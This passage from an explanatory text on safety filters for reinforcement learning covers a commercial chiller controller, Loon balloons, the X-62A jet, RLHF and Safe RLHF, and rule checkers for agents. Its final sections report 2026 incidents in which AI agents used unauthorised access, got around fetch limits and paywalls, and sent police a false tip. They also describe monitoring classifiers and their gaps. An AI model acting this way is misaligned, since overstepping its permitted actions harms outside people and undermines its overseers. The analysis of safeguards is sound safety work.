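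*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented cases. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind worked with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, to test a controller called BCOOLER on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a building. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It received more reward when the plant used less energy.

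BCOOLER isn't PPO, SAC, DQN or TD3. It trains ten neural networks on records from the plant. For any combination of settings, they predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings will reach. BCOOLER then makes each decision as follows:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves.
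2. It predicts the effects of each combination.
3. It discards every combination that it expects to push a reading past its limit.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the best energy forecast, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it explores by picking a promising combination that the networks are less sure about.

The filter in step 3 uses the disagreement between the ten networks as a safety margin. If μ is their average prediction for a reading, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions and u is an upper limit, a combination passes when

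$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

The researchers set α to 1. Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C). A combination with a predicted peak of 44.2 °F and a standard deviation of 0.5 °F passes, because the sum is 44.7 °F. A combination with a predicted peak of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.6 °F fails, although the prediction is below the limit. BCOOLER explores only combinations that have passed, so it doesn't try actions predicted to break a rule.

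The 59 limits on settings always hold, because BCOOLER can check a setting before sending it. The 24 limits on readings hold only if the predictions are right. The facility managers could accept small violations of the reading limits, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get them to say how large a penalty each violation deserved. The delivery robot example raised the same problem of choosing a penalty, and here using a limit with a margin removed the need to choose one.

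Several safeguards outside BCOOLER did not depend on its networks. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. The rule-based controller that had previously run the plant took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no combination passed the checks. The researchers and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

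Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rule-based controller in charge on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. It kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did, which is a sensible standard for a plant whose owner already accepts that controller.

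The trials were too short to remove the safeguards one at a time, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

### Finding the right limits

The facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether something was wrong, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Their first list contained mistakes. Some limits conflicted, so no combination of settings satisfied them all. Others stopped BCOOLER from taking actions that the rule-based controller took routinely. A few were so tight that both controllers broke them.

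The engineers found these mistakes by comparing the two controllers' decisions and investigating the occasions when BCOOLER had no action left. They then spent a lot of time correcting the list with Trane. This amounted to debugging the safety requirement on a working plant, which was tolerable because the old controller could take over at any moment and a mistake would usually just reduce comfort or waste energy. A team with a new delivery robot and no fallback would have to find its mistakes another way.

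A chiller, the machine that does most of the cooling, should not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off commits the plant for two hours. BCOOLER's networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. The cart had the same problem when it needed several steps to stop but its filter checked only one step ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for the number of chillers, based on expert advice and old records, and let BCOOLER choose the other settings.

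A more serious fault in the old records was that the rule-based controller did much the same thing every day. The networks could therefore predict readings well without learning how the settings affected them, and many didn't use the settings at all. The safety margin gives little warning of this, because ten networks that all leave out the settings can still make very similar predictions.

The engineers exposed the problem with tests of cause and effect. For example, running two chillers when demand is low wastes energy, so a sound network should predict lower energy use when one is turned off. They wrote tests for a few dozen such relationships, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version. This kind of acceptance test, which the previous section didn't cover, checks whether the model behind the policy is sensible but doesn't bound the failure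 rate. The networks got some relationships right only when the engineers trained them on BCOOLER's own varied data and left out about ten times as much data from the old controller.

Sensors also drift. At one point, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main pipe to 45 °F. This correction was useful as long as the main thermometer was accurate. If the main thermometer had been the faulty one, BCOOLER would have learned to keep a wrong reading within the limit.

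Another building could reuse some of this work. Both sites used the same core algorithm, and a configuration file held each site's sensors, settings and limits. A checklist of data faults from the first site made the second quicker to prepare. But someone still had to write the limits, the chiller rules and the tests of cause and effect with help from people who knew the plant.

Luo and colleagues conclude that a standard algorithm would not have worked at these plants without modification. They avoided a policy network, which PPO and SAC both use, partly because it would be hard to build one whose outputs satisfied so many limits. Their account is strong evidence of how much work a real plant takes, but weaker evidence against adding a filter to an ordinary algorithm, since the trials compared BCOOLER only with the rule-based controller. A filter that replaced PPO's unacceptable proposals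 with acceptable ones would also have enforced the 59 limits on settings.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one that Google had used to cool its own data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) counts the earlier Google system as a real-world use of reinforcement learning. Every five minutes, that system collected data from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose a combination that saved energy within the safety limits.

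*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more cautious. It doesn't count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller was not ordinary predictive control. It accepts the two commercial sites but calls them live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

The description by Luo and colleagues favours the first view, since they present both systems as reinforcement learning and several of them worked at the companies that built the earlier one. The disagreement is partly about words, because a controller that predicts the effects of many actions over 15 minutes and picks the best is close to predictive control. For a user of PPO, the practical difference is that BCOOLER already has a prediction for each action, which a filter can inspect, while PPO's policy network outputs an action without predicting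 the resulting water temperature.

The 2024 review also describes a system that controls heating and cooling at sites of the telecommunications company TELUS, where cooling equipment accounts for about 40% of energy use. Another set of agents began controlling heating and ventilation in a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe in 2020. One of the review's cases explicitly used the Lagrangian method, but its experiments lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours. If training continued on the live system, the method's tendency to overshoot and then overcorrect could easily take longer than that to appear.

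The electricity grid is a harder target than a building, whose one owner can switch back to the old controller. A local mistake on the grid can affect equipment that belongs to someone else. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys methods, including runtime safeguards with formal guarantees, for tasks from keeping the grid's frequency stable to managing demand. The remaining challenges are scaling to large power systems, handling uncertainty and fitting in with existing infrastructure.

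### Balloons

Loon came closer to using an ordinary algorithm with a wrapper. The company, owned by Google's parent, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. The balloons had no propulsion, so they steered by moving up or down to find winds blowing in a useful direction.

X's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as a "drop-in replacement" for the existing navigation controllers. The new controller used distributional Q-learning, a method related to DQN that estimates the whole range of possible returns, not just their average. Engineers trained it on tens of millions of simulated flight hours, then wrapped it in a "safety assurance layer".

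According to *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, conventional control techniques were unsuitable because wind measurements are sparse, forecasts are often wrong and the controller has to make decisions in real time. The researchers deployed a controller trained with reinforcement learning on real balloons, including in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, and it outperformed Loon's previous algorithm.

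Because training took place in simulation, early mistakes harmed no balloons. Balloons are also an easier case for a filter than the cart because they drift slowly. There is usually time to make another decision after one turns out badly, whereas with the cart there may be only a few seconds.

### A fighter jet with old limits

Aircraft leave much less room for error. In December 2022, four organisations flew different AI algorithms on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, for DARPA, the US military's research agency. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). One of the four, the company Shield AI, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate" and tested its agents in stages before live flights. The aircraft's success is therefore evidence about learned and partly learned controllers, not about PPO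 in particular.

The aircraft's main automatic safeguard, a set of "safety trips", is older than all of these algorithms. The trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. Engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine learning but left the safety trips unchanged. They could rely on these trips without first verifying the neural networks, because the aircraft already had a way to supervise experimental controllers.

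The safety pilots could also disengage the AI independently, though Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. In later tests, the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop. Even if every intercept went perfectly, 27 successes would only put the failure rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence, so the case for letting the AI fly rests mainly on the limits and the safety pilots rather than on the number of flights.

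### What was general

| System | Learner | Safeguards around it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commercial cooling plants | Networks that predict the effects of settings | Limits on settings and predicted readings, the building's own checks, the old controller and human operators | About 9% and 13% less energy |
| Loon balloons | Distributional Q-learning | A safety assurance layer around the network | Better performance than the previous controller |
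| X-62A aircraft | Several AI algorithms, some with reinforcement learning | More than 200 monitored limits and a safety pilot | No pilot takeover for safety during the dogfights |

A safeguard can work across different policies or across different machines. The X-62A's safety trips are the clearest example of one that works across policies. They supervised algorithms from four organisations without modification, but they suit only that aircraft. Similarly, the building's checks would work with any controller that sends the same 12 settings, but not at a plant with different equipment.

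A company with a PPO policy for a well-understood machine may find that most of the safety wrapper already exists, since factories and vehicles often have limits, emergency stops and older controllers. The company still has to connect these to the policy and check that they act early enough. A company that builds a new kind of machine has to supply the safeguards as well.

The physical robots in earlier sections, such as the arm protected by PACS, are closer to the second case. Their safeguards worked in research trials, but years of routine use would provide more evidence about the effects of worn parts, software updates and bored operators.

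### How language models came to use PPO

Language models are now the most widely used products of reinforcement learning. A model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily useful. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare answers and train a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wachi and colleagues credit its use in fine-tuning language models to a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, who used PPO.

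PPO fits this task with few changes. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, and an action adds the next piece of text. The reward model scores the answer when it is complete. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is typically

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

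where R is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and β is a weight. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Like the clip in PPO, it limits change and not harm. If the original model readily gives dangerous advice, the penalty makes that advice slightly harder to train away.

A single reward model also has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one number. If someone asks which two cleaning products produce a toxic gas, a detailed recipe may be both the most helpful answer and the most harmful. People who choose between that recipe and a refusal have to decide how much each quality counts, and the reward model learns the average of their decisions. The designer can't change the balance afterwards without collecting new comparisons or adding another signal.

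### A separate cost for harmful answers

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) scores harm separately from helpfulness. People compare answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and label each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. PPO then trains the language model to increase reward, using the Lagrangian method to keep the average cost score within a limit.

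Safe RLHF uses a constrained Markov decision process in which the score for a whole answer replaces a robot's running total. Wachi and colleagues describe it as a representative way to balance helpfulness against harm.

Under a budget of zero, the weight on a robot's cost can never fall. The negative scores allow the weight to fall here, because the average can drop below zero, but they also let harmless answers offset harmful ones. If 95 answers score −1 and five score +10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in twenty is harmful. A developer who wants at most one harmful answer in a thousand needs to count harmful answers rather than average their scores.

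The cost model is a learned detector, like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, so PPO can find harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. Training also ends before most users type anything. The finished model can still produce harmful answers, so a developer who wants to stop a particular one needs a filter that runs while the model is in use.

### Filters on agents

The need for safeguards is greater when a language model acts as an agent, using tools to browse websites, run programs or send messages. Tool calls take effect immediately, whereas harmful text may do nothing until someone reads it.

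A rule checker compares each proposed tool call with written conditions. Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to answer complaints and requires a person to approve any refund above £50. The checker reads the amount in the tool call and blocks anything larger. It works with any language model, just as the gate on the fast route works with any robot policy. But ten refunds of £49 to the same customer would all pass. To prevent that, the checker has to keep a running total, the same method that turns a limit on total cost into a limit at every step.

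Rules like this suit actions with clear names and amounts. Wachi and colleagues mention research on stating constraints in ordinary language, which they consider promising now that language models can interpret such constraints. A company could then write "don't mislead anyone" as its rule. But some program has to decide whether a message is misleading, and that program is usually another learned model.

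A classifier can learn from examples to recognise unsafe behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes one that monitors the company's own models during tests. It looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape the testing environment or probe it aggressively. When it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

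This is a safety filter because it has a detector, acts before the harm occurs, and has a fallback. However, its detector is learned, so it has the weaknesses of a safety critic and lacks the guarantees of a verified model.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents at Anthropic and one of its outside testers show what happens when such safeguards are missing or cover the wrong thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, they were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect the released products.

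In robotics terms, this was mainly a failure of state estimation. The models had false information about whether they were in a simulation, where an attack is harmless, or on a real server, where the same attack is a violation. Cutting the network connection would have prevented the harm even with that false information.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up later. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

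The worst behaviour appears to be rare, which is reassuring but also makes a classifier harder to train. Four incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts are far too few for a classifier to learn much from, so developers have to construct examples and hope that they resemble the real ones.

The rate can be much higher in a demanding test. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), and these affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. Like the benchmark results for plain PPO, this figure describes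 a policy without its filter, so it is a good reason to have a filter but doesn't show how often the released product fails.

#### Ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is more relevant to everyday agents. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
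- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. But the examples came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), so a safeguard designed only for cybersecurity tests would not have covered them.

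In most cases, the model couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence. Rewarding finished tasks could encourage it, much as rewarding agents for reaching goals led those trained with plain PPO to drive across hazards.

The best-documented case involved a web form. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic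 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

A rule checker that enforced those instructions literally might well have allowed the tip. As in the box puzzle, but in a more serious setting, the agent causes harm that the requirement doesn't cover. Prohibiting all web forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked a good deal of harmless work, because many websites use a form for their search box.

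The police system marked Claude's false tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. This was luck for Anthropic, since the safeguard belonged to the police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), reminded people that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

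The classifier from August might not have helped either. Its stated targets are escapes, aggressive probing and unexpected internet access, but this agent was supposed to be on the internet and used a public form normally.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". According to the PyTorchKR summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. The company also points out that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on several layers of defence, including training and classifiers.

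### Why robot filters do not carry over

A model-based filter for a robot needs a state, a model, a safe set and a fallback policy. Language-model agents have only rough substitutes for these, and developers don't agree on what the substitutes should be.

The cart's state is its speed and its distance from the wall. An agent's conversation records what the agent has read and done, but not who will receive a message, whether a website is real, or what other programs are doing. The models in the cybersecurity incidents had a complete record of their instructions but lacked the most important fact about their situation.

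A robot's safety filter evaluates an action by its effect, so it treats two different motor commands with the same effect alike. A checker that reads only the text of a tool call can treat equivalent actions differently, such as opening a shortened link and opening the full address of the same page. To compare their effects, the checker would first have to follow the link safely. There are also no equations for predicting some effects, such as how a police officer will respond to a tip.

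The closest thing to a safe set is a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to outside systems. If the isolation is perfect, every action inside leaves the agent inside, which is the property a safe set needs. In the internal tests it reviewed in August, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. A sandbox is therefore a strong safeguard when people set it up correctly, but an agent can't stay inside one if its task requires outside systems, as booking a flight does.

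Outside the sandbox, what counts as safe also depends on the user. The force limit on a robot's joint is the same for every owner, but one company may want its agent to submit forms to government agencies all day, while another would consider a single submission a serious violation.

Ending the task and calling a person is a reasonable fallback if the agent has not yet done anything irreversible. It works best when the filter acts before the tool call. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records can leave some in the old system and some in the new one. The equivalent of the robot arm's stopping path would be a plan for undoing every completed step, prepared before the agent takes the next one. Engineers can often prepare such a plan for a database, but a message to the police can't be unsent, so the filter has to block it before the agent sends it.
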